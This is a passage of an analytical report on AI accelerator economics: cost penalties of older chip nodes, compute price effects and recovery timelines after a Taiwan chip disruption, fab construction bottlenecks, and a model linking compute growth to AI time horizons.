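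Using an older chip design can raise the cost of computing power as much as using an older node. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, compares the H200 with the newer B300, both made with TSMC's 4 nm technology. It estimates that a training cluster of H200s would cost about 50% more than an equally fast cluster of B300s if both used 8-bit numbers, and five times as much if developers could train with 4-bit numbers, which only the B300 supports in hardware. For many kinds of inference, the two chips cost about the same.

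A 1.5-fold increase in the cost of computing power would undo about one year of normal progress. According to Epoch AI, the performance that a dollar of AI chips buys has grown about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell chips took over. At the average rate, a two-year freeze in chip technology would leave buyers paying about 2.2 times as much as they had expected for the same computing power, even if new chips cost no more than before.

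### Where the tenfold estimates come from

Estimates of the cost of older nodes are often much higher than these. *AI Chips*, an influential 2020 paper by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concluded that costs and delays are at least ten times greater with older AI chips than with the newest ones, largely because older chips use so much energy.

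Their cost model estimated what a foundry would charge for a chip on each node. CSET's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000* reproduces the prices. The last column is the wafer price divided by the chip price.

| Node | Price per wafer, 2020 | Price per chip | Chips per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/12 nm | $3,984 | $331 | 12 |
| 10 nm | $5,992 | $274 | 22 |
| 7 nm | $9,346 | $233 | 40 |
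| 5 nm | $16,988 | $238 | 71 |

Almost six times as many chips fit on a wafer at 5 nm as at 16/12 nm, so the chips in the model evidently have similar numbers of transistors, which take up less area on newer nodes. Foundries charge only 1.4 times as much for a 16/12 nm chip as for a 5 nm one, and a 7 nm chip is slightly cheaper than the 5 nm one. Nearly all of a tenfold difference in cost must therefore come from running the chips.

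Energy looks more important in this model because the chip is so cheap. A 300-watt chip that runs for three years uses about $710 of electricity at 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. Suppose an older chip did the same work with ten times the energy. If both chips cost $238, the older one would cost almost eight times as much to buy and run. If each cost $21,000 with its share of a server, as the A100 does in the calculation above, the older one would cost only 1.3 times as much. Foundry prices are relevant to a government that makes chips for itself at cost, but AI companies have to pay market prices.

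The tenfold estimate also refers to much older nodes than the ones AI companies would use after a disruption. CSET's *Why AI Chips Matter*, a shorter brief based on the same research, says "state-of-the-art" chips are at least ten times more cost-effective than old ones over three years, and it counts every chip at 16 nm or below as state of the art. A 7 nm or 12 nm accelerator from Samsung or GlobalFoundries would therefore count as state of the art. Other published multiples have the same problem. Buteau's *Compute Is Not a Commodity* cites an estimate of 33 times for "leading" against "trailing" nodes and warns that it depends on the reference design, the electricity price and how heavily operators use the chips.

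Yadav and Reason give no source or calculation for their estimate that total training cost would increase by "less than 10 to 20 times". Earlier in their report they cite Khan and Mann for the cost of training a model, so the tenfold estimate may have come from there too, but this is a guess. CSET gives ten times as a lower bound, while Yadav and Reason's wording makes it closer to an upper bound.

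A 10- to 20-fold increase is a reasonable upper bound for the cost of computing power. Using Blackwell's design on 7 nm would cost 1.5 times as much as on 4 nm and about twice as much as on 3 nm. On 12 nm it would cost about five times as much as on 3 nm. The cost would be 10 to 20 times as high only if a buyer combined an old node with an old design. For example, if Rubin cuts the cost of an operation to a third of Blackwell's, training on A100s would cost 9 to 17 times as much as on Rubin, depending on the number format. The total cost of developing a model would rise by a smaller multiple in each case, because it includes researchers' salaries, which don't depend on the process node.

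### Can cheap electricity make up for inefficient chips?

Some people argue that a country with cheap electricity can compete using inefficient chips. If a chip needs four times as much energy per operation but electricity costs a quarter as much, the electricity for each operation costs the same. By this reasoning, AI companies could move data centres to wherever electricity is cheapest and lose little by using chips made on older nodes.

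The argument is right about electricity but leaves out the cost of the chips. A 7 nm Blackwell would use about 1.45 times as much energy per operation. A fall in the electricity price from 9 cents to 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, which ChinaTalk gives as the average industrial price in China, would cancel that extra cost. The extra half a chip would still cost $30,000. In the table above, hardware for the 7 nm version costs $90,000, while the ordinary Blackwell costs $76,000 including its building and five years of power. The 7 nm version would therefore be more expensive even if its electricity and building were free.

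ChinaTalk's comparison of two 400-megawatt data centres shows that cheap electricity has only a small effect on the cost of computing. Over three years, the American data centre's electricity costs just under $600 million, while its Blackwell racks cost $5.6 billion. The Chinese one uses Huawei's 7 nm CloudMatrix systems, and its costs are about $250 million lower for electricity and $1.6 billion lower for construction. Each operation still costs about 30% more there, counting only the operations that memory bandwidth allows. With American building, power and labour costs, each would cost about 67% more. Cheaper construction accounts for most of the difference between those two figures. The comparison is very sensitive to Nvidia's prices. If Nvidia's GPUs cost $60,000 each, the Chinese data centre's cost disadvantage would disappear.

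Cheap electricity matters more for accelerators that companies already own. Their purchase price is a sunk cost, so an owner only has to earn back the running costs. An A100 uses about 8 cents of electricity an hour at American prices. After a disruption, any operator with space for it would keep it running, even if electricity cost three times as much.

### What scarcity does to prices

Compute was already scarce in 2026. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports in *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) that renting an H100 chip cost more in spring 2026 than it had several years earlier. Normally a chip's rent falls as better ones arrive. Rent for the newer B200 rose about 15%, from about $4.40 an hour in January to $5.04 in mid-March.

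Spread over every hour of five years, the $76,000 production cost of a Blackwell calculated above comes to $1.74 an hour. An owner who wanted to recover the hardware cost in three years would need about $2.65 an hour. The market rent was therefore two to three times the basic cost before any disruption. Interest, staff, idle hours and normal profit explain part of the gap, and scarcity probably explains much of the rest.

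Memory prices rose much further. CNAS reports that some types of ordinary memory chip rose by over 600% in 2025, and long-term storage chips by over 300%. Demand had grown faster than memory makers could expand, even though no factory had gone out of action. Contract customers often pay less than the highest quoted prices, but memory is still a useful precedent for how prices can rise several times over when supply can't respond.

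The best-known estimate for a disruption in Taiwan is much milder. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, reports that staff at the US International Trade Commission forecast in a 2023 working paper that American buyers would pay 59% more for logic chips. Jones and Krulikowski (2024) state in a trade briefing that such staff research does not represent the Commission's views.

The 59% price increase is an average for logic chips, a much broader market than accelerators. Taiwan supplies 44% of American logic chip imports, according to ITIF, and the rest come from countries whose fabs would keep running. But accelerator buyers would lose at least 90% of new deliveries. The increase is also a poor guide to what an accelerator would cost to make, since a 59% rise in 2020 wafer prices would add about $420 to a Blackwell GPU, or around 1% of its price.

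The estimate is more useful as evidence of how buyers respond to scarcity. Economists describe this response by the elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. If ε stays constant, a fall in quantity from Q₀ to Q raises the price from P₀ to P as follows:

P/P₀ = (Q/Q₀)^(−1/ε)

If a 44% fall in supply raises prices by 59%, ε is about 1.3. ε would be lower if other countries replaced some of the lost chips, because a smaller shortage would then have caused the same price rise.

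AI developers can rent old chips as well as new ones, so their costs depend on the total installed stock. In the middle case for production outside Taiwan, the stock after one year would be about 40% of what it would have been without a disruption, and 17% after two years. The table shows how much more it would cost to rent a unit of compute than it would without a disruption, if demand kept growing as before.

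| Elasticity of demand | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 times | 35 times |
| 1 | 2.5 times | 6 times |
| 1.3 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 2 | 1.6 times | 2.4 times |

Nobody has measured this elasticity for AI compute during a severe shortage. A value near 1 seems reasonable, because a large price rise would drive out low-value uses, such as generating videos for fun, while leading developers would cut back much less. The 35-fold increase depends on assuming that demand grows sixfold in two years and that almost nobody buys less as the price rises, but at that price most customers would stop using AI products.

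The price of compute normally falls, so rents would rise less compared with their level before the disruption than compared with what they would have been without it. If the price would otherwise have fallen at the pace of Epoch AI's trend in chip prices, rents at double the no-disruption level after one year would be about a third higher per operation than on the day the disruption began. Rents at four times the no-disruption level after two years would be 1.8 times as high as on that day.

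The price of new accelerators could rise quickly, but rents would limit how far. Applying the formula to new deliveries alone, with ε at 1.3 and only 4% of supply left, gives a 12-fold price rise. Hardly anyone would pay 12 times the old price for a chip that earned twice the old rent. Buyers would turn to second-hand H100s and rented machines instead, so the price of a new chip would depend on the rent they expected it to earn over the whole shortage.

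### Could buyers still pay?

A disruption in Taiwan would also damage the economy that pays for AI. Invezz's *A $10-trillion reckoning* reports Bloomberg's estimates for an invasion and a blockade. The table compares them with the forecast Jacobs describes from the 2022 report for the Semiconductor Industry Association.

| Scenario | World output | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion (Bloomberg) | −10.2% | −6.7% | −16.7% |
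| Blockade (Bloomberg) | −5% | −3.3% | −8.9% |
| Loss of Taiwan's chips (Semiconductor Industry Association) | – | −11% | – |

The industry's 11% estimate is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's numbers. It covers only the loss of chips, yet it exceeds Bloomberg's figure for an invasion, which would disrupt far more than the chip trade. American chip companies also had a reason to promote a high estimate, since they wanted public money for domestic fabs. A fall of 3% to 7% in American output seems more plausible, but that would still be a severe recession.

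Investment in AI could fall much further than output. Companies cut investment quickly when sales drop, and share prices would fall too. BCA Research, an investment research firm, forecasts that the S&P 500 would fall 40% in a full war and 10% in a blockade, according to Invezz. Companies that rely on new investors to pay for compute would be in trouble sooner than Google or Microsoft, which can pay from advertising and software sales.

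Even so, buyers would probably have more than enough money for the few new accelerators on sale in the first year. By Epoch AI's estimates, they spent about $60 billion on accelerators in the last quarter of 2025, or roughly $13,000 per H100 equivalent. In the middle case, deliveries just after a disruption at the end of 2026 would run at 1.8 million H100 equivalents a year, which would cost $23 billion at that price. CNAS reports that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned to invest almost $700 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure. If they cut that by 90%, they could still buy all the new accelerators at three times the old price.

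Budgets would matter more as production recovered. In the middle case, production after two years is 9 million H100 equivalents a year, worth $117 billion at the old price. AI companies would need enough money to buy those chips, and chipmakers would need to be confident that the companies had it before building more fabs. A long recession could therefore reduce supply later even if it did not change the number of chips sold in the first year.

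A recession would also hold down rents, because businesses would buy fewer AI services. With the stock at 40% of its undisrupted size after a year, demand would have to be 60% lower than expected to eliminate the shortage. If demand were 30% lower and ε were 1.3, rents would be about 1.5 times their undisrupted level instead of twice. Demand that weak is plausible in a war, particularly if investors had already begun to doubt that AI would pay off.

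Tighter credit would mostly hurt companies that borrow to build data centres. Without new chips they would need fewer new buildings, but they would still have to repay existing loans. Owners of working accelerators would fare better, since a shortage would make their hardware worth more as collateral. Some indebted cloud companies might still fail if they had borrowed against chips that never arrived, but their existing machines would probably go to another owner and keep running.

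Governments could replace part of the lost private money. IFP's scenarios for chip exports assume that China would provide up to $15 billion in subsidies to make up for less cost-effective hardware. American support for public research is tiny by comparison. CNAS reports that Congress approved $30 million, or one dollar for every $23,000 of planned private AI investment, for the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics access to compute. In a war, the US government could borrow and spend far more, most likely on military uses and one or two leading laboratories. Academics would probably lose access to compute first because they have little money to bid for it.

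### More money for the same chips

Larger budgets would have little effect on chip production in the short term, because a fab that already runs day and night cannot quickly make more wafers. In the staff estimate that ITIF reports, American producers raise their output by at most 5%, despite the 59% price rise. If the elasticity of supply stayed the same, a tenfold price rise would increase production by only about a quarter.

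The 2026 shortage showed, on a smaller scale, that buyers can't always get more chips by paying more. According to CNAS, Nvidia and Broadcom reportedly asked TSMC for more capacity but were turned down. Analysts cut their forecast for Google's 2026 accelerator production from 4 million to 3 million chips because packaging capacity was limited. TSMC also reserves wafers for long-standing customers such as Apple, even when others would pay more. CNAS concludes that because long contracts tie up so much capacity, more of it is "unavailable at any price".

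Buyers can take chips from one another, though. IFP argues that H200s made for China would use scarce wafers, memory and packaging that would otherwise go into chips for American customers. When uncertainty over export rules stalled H200 sales to China in March 2026, Nvidia moved the TSMC capacity for those chips to Rubin.

In late 2025, companies spent $60 billion in a quarter on 4.5 million H100 equivalents. If packaging limited output to 4% of that level, only 180,000 would be on sale each quarter. If buyers competed for them with the same $60 billion, each would cost about $333,000. Doubling their budgets would raise the price to $667,000 without increasing the supply. Prices this high are unlikely, because buyers would rather rent existing chips.

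High prices could increase supply by persuading some phone makers to give up wafers and by making costlier chips worth producing. If rents doubled, a 7 nm accelerator that cost 1.5 times as much per operation could earn a healthy profit. With enough spare 7 nm wafers, memory and packaging, competition from such chips would keep the price of compute from staying far above 1.5 times its old level. But because packaging is short outside Taiwan, companies could not make nearly enough of these chips in the first two years, so scarcity would set the price instead.

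Until then, most of the extra spending would go to the owners of existing accelerators. Labs that belong to those owners, such as Google's and Meta's, would not pay higher rent, but their parent companies would forgo the income from renting the accelerators to outside customers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent their computing power, so they would have to match what other customers offered as their contracts ended.

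## How long it takes to restore supply

High rents would last until chip deliveries recovered, meaning that they returned to their yearly level from just before the disruption. Catching up with the growth that buyers had expected would take longer. If the disruption left Taiwan's fabs intact and usable, TSMC could restart them within days or months. Otherwise, chip designers would have to move their designs to other foundries, and companies would have to build new fabs, which takes years.

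### Restarting an intact fab

A fab can stop without any visible damage. Its machines position wafers to within a few nanometres, so after an earthquake or a power cut engineers have to check each machine, recalibrate it and run test wafers. They also have to decide which half-finished wafers are still good. Some steps must follow the previous one within hours, or the wafer's exposed surface starts to oxidise and the wafer has to be scrapped.

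| Event | Fabs | Stopped for | Full output after | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake, Taiwan, September 1999 | TSMC and others, Hsinchu | Several days, mostly for lack of power | About 2 weeks | – |
| Earthquake, Japan, March 2011 | Renesas, Naka | Almost 3 months | More than 6 months | – |
| Freeze, Texas, February 2021 | Samsung, Austin | Several weeks | About 6 weeks | About 71,000 wafers affected |
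| Fire, Japan, March 2021 | Renesas, Naka | 4 weeks | 14 weeks | 23 machines |
| Earthquake, Taiwan, April 2024 | TSMC | Hours to 3 days | 3 days | About NT$3 billion |
| Earthquake, Taiwan, January 2025 | TSMC | Up to a few days | A few days | About NT$5.3 billion |

The rows for 1999, 2011 and 2021 are rounded from widely reported company announcements, and the 1999 row is the least certain.

The magnitude 7.2 earthquake in April 2024 was Taiwan's largest in 25 years. According to TSMC's *Q1 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2024), more than 70% of the company's machines were working again within 10 hours, and all of them by the end of the third day. DIGITIMES reported that newer fabs such as Fab 18, which makes 5 nm and 3 nm chips, passed 80% in that time. The power stayed on, and the EUV machines were unharmed. TSMC scrapped some wafers but expected to make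 up most of the lost production within the quarter.

The January 2025 earthquake was weaker, at magnitude 6.4, but it cost TSMC more. TSMC (2025) attributed the loss to wafers it had to scrap after the earthquake and its aftershocks. It did not say how many, but its revenue forecast gives a rough limit on the lost sales. Before the earthquake, TSMC expected revenue of $25 billion to $25.8 billion for the quarter, and afterwards it expected to land near the bottom of that range. A drop from the middle of the range to the bottom would be $400 million, or about a day and a half of sales. TrendForce's *TSMC Expects Q1 Revenue at Lower End of Guidance due to Earthquake* (2025) reports that production returned to normal within a few days.

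Both earthquakes destroyed very few of the wafers in progress. A stop that ruined most of them would be far more costly, because a wafer spends about three months in a fab. The loss, measured in months of normal output, is roughly

lost output = T + wC

where T is the length of the stop, w is the share of half-finished wafers that engineers have to scrap, and C is the time a wafer takes to get through the fab. If C is three months, a one-month stop that ruins a tenth of the wafers costs 1.3 months of output. If it ruins all of them, it costs four months, because the fab has nothing to deliver until new wafers have gone through every step. For Taiwan as a whole, that would be 30% of a year's world output of advanced chips, compared with 7.5% for the month of stoppage alone.

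Samsung had some warning before the Texas freeze cut off its power, so it could shut down its Austin fab in an orderly way, but the fab still took about six weeks to return to normal. Renesas, a Japanese maker of car chips, had worse problems because it had to replace machines. The 2021 fire burned only a small part of its clean room, but a production line needs every kind of machine, so losing a few can stop all of it. After the 2011 earthquake, customers and suppliers sent workers to help Renesas, up to 2,500 a day in total, and production resumed about a month earlier than the company had first hoped. These were older production lines, and an EUV machine would be much harder to replace than the machines they used.

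These outages are a poor guide to restarting a fab that has been idle for a year, as it would be in a long blockade. If the clean rooms had kept their power and staff had kept maintaining the machines, TSMC might need about three months to run new wafers through the line. If dust and moisture had got in, or light-sensitive coatings had expired and suppliers had closed, it could easily need nine months or more.

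### The gas and helium scare of 2026

The war in Iran came close to testing Taiwan's energy supply. Taiwan generated 48% of its electricity from liquefied natural gas in 2025, up from 21% in 2019, and a third of its imported gas came from Qatar, according to Miller's *Usines de puces électroniques*. The island stored only enough gas for about 11 days. TSMC uses about a tenth of Taiwan's electricity.

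The war stopped gas tankers from passing through the Strait of Hormuz. *Global chip supply chain under threat as US-Iran conflict enters third week* (Tom's Hardware, March 2026) reports that Taiwanese authorities had already secured gas for March, April and half of May, and that Morgan Stanley estimated several weeks' worth was on its way. These supplies are good reason to doubt the article's headline claim that the blockade was "days away from crippling" Taiwan's chip industry. Taiwan could also burn more coal, as Miller points out.

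Helium looked like the more serious problem. Fabs use it to cool wafers and machines. Taiwan's chipmakers got nearly 88% of their rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). Miller warned that a shortage was likely if Qatar's exports stayed suspended beyond April, because a fab needs months to approve helium from a new supplier. Qatar's supply was still faltering in July, but customs data show that the United States had by then become the main source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*).

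TSMC almost certainly did not lose much output. On the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) in April, its finance chief said that it bought helium from several regions, had safety stocks and expected no near-term effect on its operations, though he expected some chemicals and gases to become more expensive. Three months later, TSMC reported second-quarter revenue of $40.2 billion, at the top of its forecast, and said that it had used more of its capacity than in the first quarter. It could hardly have done that if it had been short of power or helium, and its record third-quarter profit is further evidence that it kept up production.

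Taiwan had to manage without Qatari gas for most of this time. The state energy company, CPC, expected shipments to resume in early September at the earliest, and only if the strait reopened (Liu 2026, *Qatari LNG could reach Taiwan by September*). Taiwan therefore needed substitutes for about five months.

In July, Intel's former chief executive Pat Gelsinger warned that a disruption to Taiwan's energy supply could devastate the global economy. The economics ministry dismissed his concerns, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026). The ministry had a good record to cite, but it covers only the loss of one supplier while ships from everywhere else could still reach Taiwan. A blockade would also keep out the American gas and helium, and the coal. The events of 2026 are strong evidence that TSMC can survive a shortage of particular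 supplies for several months, but they provide little evidence of how it would fare in a cut-off.

### Moving a design to another foundry

If TSMC's Taiwanese fabs stayed closed, chip designers could move production fastest to the company's Arizona plant. Nvidia already has a Blackwell design for that plant, so its new orders would take about three months in the fab, plus the time needed to finish Apple's and AMD's wafers first. Moving to Samsung or Intel would take much longer. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has estimated that the whole process takes about five years.

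He did not say how long each step takes. The table gives rough estimates for moving a large accelerator to a process already in production.

| Step | Ordinary project | Emergency | What can happen at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity contract | 3–6 months | Weeks | Early design work |
| Redesign | 12–18 months | 9–12 months | Test chips, package design |
| Masks | 2–3 months | 1 month | The first steps of fabrication |
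| First silicon | 3–4 months | 2–3 months | Preparing test equipment and servers |
| Testing and corrections | 6–9 months | 3–6 months | Software, packaging trials |
| Raising yield | 12–24 months | 9–12 months | Selling the chips that work |
| Packaging | 6–12 months | 4–6 months | Everything after the redesign |

The contract could be the easiest step to shorten. Samsung and Intel have existing customers, so an AI company would normally have to wait for free capacity or pay for new machines in advance. In an emergency, it could buy another customer's place in the queue, or a government could tell the foundry whom to serve first. Engineers could start work as soon as they had the foundry's design rules, before the contract was final.

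Redesigning the chip for a new process takes longer than any other step before production. Much of a large chip consists of ready-made blocks from other companies, such as the circuits that connect it to memory or to other chips. These blocks are sensitive to exactly how the transistors behave, so a supplier has to design a version for the new process and test it in silicon. If a suitable version already exists, the chip designer can save months. Adding engineers helps up to a point, but they can't finish the chip until the last block is ready.

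The machines limit how quickly masks and first silicon can be made. An advanced chip can need about 80 patterned layers, and at one to one and a half days per layer, a wafer takes 80 to 120 days. A foundry can cut this to about two months for a few urgent wafers by moving them to the front of every queue. It can't do this for every wafer, because the queues would reappear. The fab can also start on the lowest layers while the mask shop is still making masks for the upper ones.

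The first samples of a complicated chip usually contain mistakes. To save time, engineers hold back some wafers after the transistors are finished but before the wiring goes on. If a mistake can be fixed in the wiring, they need only a few new masks and can finish the wafers they held back. If the mistake is in the transistors, they have to restart fabrication.

Several of these steps overlap, so the total time is shorter than their sum. In an emergency, redesign, masks, first silicon and testing would take about 15 to 22 months in sequence. The first production wafers would take another three months, so volume sales would begin after about a year and a half to two years. An ordinary project would take two to three years to reach the same point. Yield would still be low at first, but an urgent move to a line that is already running would take less than half of Wei's five years.

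Even TSMC needs years to turn a new process into a large business. Its 3 nm process started to ramp up in late 2022 and accounted for 9% of wafer revenue in the first quarter of 2024, when phone sales were seasonally weak, and 30% in the second quarter of 2026. The 2 nm process entered volume production in late 2025 and had reached only 3% by the same quarter. These shares depend on demand and prices as well as yield, so they do not directly measure how fast a fab can expand. They suggest, though, that the date a production line opens is a poor guide to when it will add much supply.

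Two recent projects suggest how far companies have already prepared. Tesla should get chips in volume from Samsung about two years after signing its contract, though Samsung was also finishing the factory during that time. An analyst on TSMC's April call noted that Samsung makes the LPU, an inference chip from a business that Nvidia acquired. Nvidia could order more of these chips without redesigning them, if Samsung had the capacity. A company that paid for a second version of its main accelerator before a disruption would save most of the first year and a half.

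### Building new fabs

TSMC says a new fab takes two to three years to build and then one to two years to ramp up. Its Arizona fabs have been somewhat slower.

| Milestone | Arizona fab 1 (4 nm) | Arizona fab 2 (3 nm) |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | May 2020 | December 2022 |
| Start of construction | April 2021 | By December 2022 |
| First machines arrive | December 2022 | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
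| First engineering wafers | April 2024 | – |
| Volume production | Late 2024 | Third quarter of 2027 (planned) |
| Target at the announcement | 2024 | 2026 |

TSMC's first Arizona fab took about three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production. In 2023, TSMC postponed the opening from 2024 to 2025, blaming a shortage of workers who could install the machines, and sent technicians from Taiwan. The fab opened in late 2024, slightly ahead of the new date, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase*.

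The second fab had a much longer pause partway through construction. Its steel frame was complete by April 2024, but TSMC at the time expected volume production only in 2028. Demand for AI chips led TSMC to speed up. The building was finished by April 2026, Chen reported in July that machines would arrive in the fourth quarter, and 聯合新聞網 reports that installation was under way by mid-October. TSMC told investors that the schedule for its Arizona investments depends on the market, so the table includes some years when TSMC chose not to hurry.

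Intel has done the same on a larger scale. It began building Fab 62 in Arizona in 2021, and the building has been ready for some time. Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona* reports that Intel is now installing machines and expects to start operating the fab by the end of 2028. Intel has not said which process it will use or how many wafers the fab will make. After a disruption, a company with an empty clean room like this could skip construction and start installing machines.

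Location explains less of the delay than people often assume. John VerWey's *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021), a CSET brief, found that fabs built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 584 days from the start of construction to production in Japan, 620 in South Korea, 654 in Taiwan, 701 in China and 736 in the United States. TSMC's first Arizona fab took over 1,300 days. Since the American average is less than three months longer than Taiwan's, most of that fab's delay must have other causes, such as its size, its complexity and the company's lack of experience there. TSMC's first Japanese fab opened within two years of the start of construction and reached volume production after about two years and eight months, but it makes chips on much older nodes.

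#### Lithography machines

ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, delivered between 40 and 50 of them a year in 2024 and 2025. An ordinary order takes a year or more to fill, because parts such as the mirrors are very slow to make. The number that a fab needs is roughly

machines = wafers per month × EUV exposures per wafer ÷ exposures per machine per month

If a machine exposes 100 wafers an hour and works 85% of the time, it makes about 60,000 exposures a month. A wafer might need 20 exposures. Replacing the 90,000 wafers a month that AI used before the disruption would take 30 machines, or about eight months of ASML's production at the 2025 rate. Replacing all of TSMC's planned 3 nm capacity, 165,000 wafers a month, would take 55 machines.

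By these numbers, EUV machines are a less severe bottleneck than their reputation suggests, at least for AI alone. TSMC would no longer need machines for its planned Taiwanese fabs, so ASML could send those to Arizona, Texas, Japan or South Korea. An analyst on TSMC's July call said that ASML had just announced more EUV capacity for 2028. But phone, PC and military customers would also want replacement fabs, and each fab needs many other kinds of machine. Late etching machines, for example, would delay a fab even if it had all the lithography machines it needed.

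#### Engineers

TSMC employs more than 3,500 people in Arizona. The White House expects the whole site, with 10 fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre, to create 10,000 direct jobs. An emergency programme would need several thousand more engineers and technicians within two or three years, while Samsung and Intel were also hiring.

Many people could learn routine chip-factory work in months, but working out why yield has fallen or which of a thousand steps is causing a defect takes years of experience. Most people with that experience on TSMC's processes live in Taiwan. The speed of recovery might depend as much on whether they could leave after a war as on how much money was spent.

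The next generations of chips would also arrive late. TSMC says a new process such as A14, planned for 2028, takes five to seven years to develop, build and ramp up. It starts new processes in Taiwan because early production requires close work with its researchers. Its Arizona research centre could eventually help, but until then replacement fabs would mostly restore existing processes, while Samsung and Intel continued to develop their own.

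### What an emergency programme could shorten

Money would not be the main obstacle. TSMC plans to spend $265 billion on the 13 facilities in Arizona, an average of about $20 billion each. Even at $25 billion each, three fabs would cost $75 billion, roughly a tenth of what the five biggest AI investors planned to spend in 2026. A recession could make private investors reluctant, but governments would have a strong reason to fund the rebuilding.

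| Step | Ordinary time | Emergency | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site, permits and plans | 6–12 months | 1–3 months | Mostly political will |
| Building and clean room | 24–36 months | 15–24 months | Skilled builders, specialised parts |
| Ordering machines | 12–18 months, during construction | 9–15 months | Toolmakers' output |
| Installing machines | 9–12 months, partly during construction | 6–9 months | Technicians |
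| Ramping up | 12–24 months | 9–15 months | Wafer cycle time, experience |

These are also rough estimates, except for the building and ramp-up times in an ordinary project, which are based on TSMC's. In an emergency, governments can waive permits, and builders can work around the clock, as they did at TSMC's first Japanese fab. If companies also order machines on the first day and install them in one part of the clean room while builders finish another, the fab might reach volume production in two to two and a half years and full output about a year later. Using an existing building could save another year.

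Ramping up production is the hardest step to speed up. Engineers change something on the production line, wait for the finished wafers, test them and decide what to change next. If a wafer takes three months, they get only four complete rounds a year. They can test several ideas in each round and study some steps on partly finished wafers, but they can't use a round's full results until it ends. Engineers can ramp up a second fab faster by copying the first. TSMC has this advantage in Arizona, but Samsung or Intel wouldn't have it if they had to start from an immature process.

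Any delay in starting a programme also adds to the time it takes to restore supply. *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* (Martin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) describes a tabletop exercise that RAND, a research organisation, held with US executive branch officials, congressional staff and companies that depend on chips. The players had to respond to Chinese attempts to unify with Taiwan, some peaceful and some contested. They found no good short-term response in either case, and the United States never gained an advantage. Most players did not know how long it would take to create an alternative supply or how much it would cost.

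The tabletop exercise is useful as evidence about how officials make decisions, but it can't measure how long a fab takes to build, and it took place before TSMC's Arizona fab opened. Officials who expect replacement chips within a year may spend that year on stockpiles and diplomacy, and start construction only when those have failed. American officials have probably learned a lot since 2023, after several years of subsidies and public arguments about Taiwan, but a delay of six months to a year before large projects began would not be surprising.

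### Recovery ranges

The table shows the time from the start of each disruption until yearly deliveries return to their previous level. The interruption lasts one month, and the cut-off lasts one year.

| Case | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption | 6 weeks | 4 months | 8 months |
| Cut-off | 13 months | 17 months | 2 years |
| Permanent loss | 4 years | 6 years | 9 years |

In the fast scenario, nearly all of the half-finished wafers survive, as they did in 2024 and 2025. In the middle scenario, most of them are lost, and the fabs need about three months to replace them. In the slow scenario, machines are damaged, and the disruption is somewhat worse than Renesas's in 2011.

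Recovery from a cut-off depends on the state of the fabs when exports resume. If they kept running, deliveries could briefly exceed their old level as the stored chips shipped. The middle version allows five months to restart fabs that ran out of supplies but kept their clean rooms in good condition. The slow version allows a year to deal with missing staff, spoiled materials and some repairs.

The permanent-loss figures follow from the number of wafers that AI needs. In the middle case for production outside Taiwan, AI gets about 31,000 advanced wafers a month after two years, 59,000 fewer than it needs. Three more fabs, each making 25,000 wafers a month, would fill that gap if they gave AI four-fifths of their output. If construction began immediately, with emergency powers and experienced TSMC engineers, those fabs could be at full output after about four years. The middle figure adds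 a year of indecision and assumes a more ordinary pace of construction. The slow figure assumes that most of TSMC's engineers are unavailable and that investors hesitate. New packaging lines would also have to open, but companies can build those faster than fabs.

These ranges depend heavily on judgement, especially the upper end. They are longer than a Taiwanese researcher's prediction that a missile strike would mean three years without new iPhones, but Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan to up defense spending and develop Iron Dome-inspired missile protection* gives no method for his figure. Better chip designs could speed up the recovery, because deliveries are measured in compute rather than wafers. From the H100 to Blackwell, 8-bit arithmetic per die rose by about a quarter in two years on closely related processes. At that pace, each wafer would provide about 75% more compute after five years,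 and the middle figure for permanent loss would fall from six years to about five.

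## How AI progress responds to slower compute growth

After a permanent loss of Taiwan's fabs, chip deliveries would stay below their old level for years. In the middle case for production outside Taiwan, the installed stock of chips would grow by only about 5% in the first two years. AI developers would keep the compute they had, but they had planned on several times more. The slowdown in their progress would depend on how much of their past progress came from growing compute, and on whether researchers could keep finding better methods without that growth.

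### A model of compute and time horizons

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) links compute to a measure of AI capability called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures time horizons mostly with software tasks. The longest time horizon of any model doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

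Their first equation is

Y = F(AC)

where Y is the time horizon, C is the compute used to train the AI model, and A is the efficiency of the training methods. If researchers double A, they get the same result from half the training compute. The product AC is called effective compute, and F is the function that turns it into a time horizon.

The second equation describes how methods improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

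E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The exponent λ measures how much extra experimental compute speeds up discovery. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times the compute to make discoveries twice as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Economists have long used similar equations to model innovation, but normally with researchers as the input. Whitfill and colleagues use compute instead because they assume that a lack of experiments holds back AI research more than a lack of people does.

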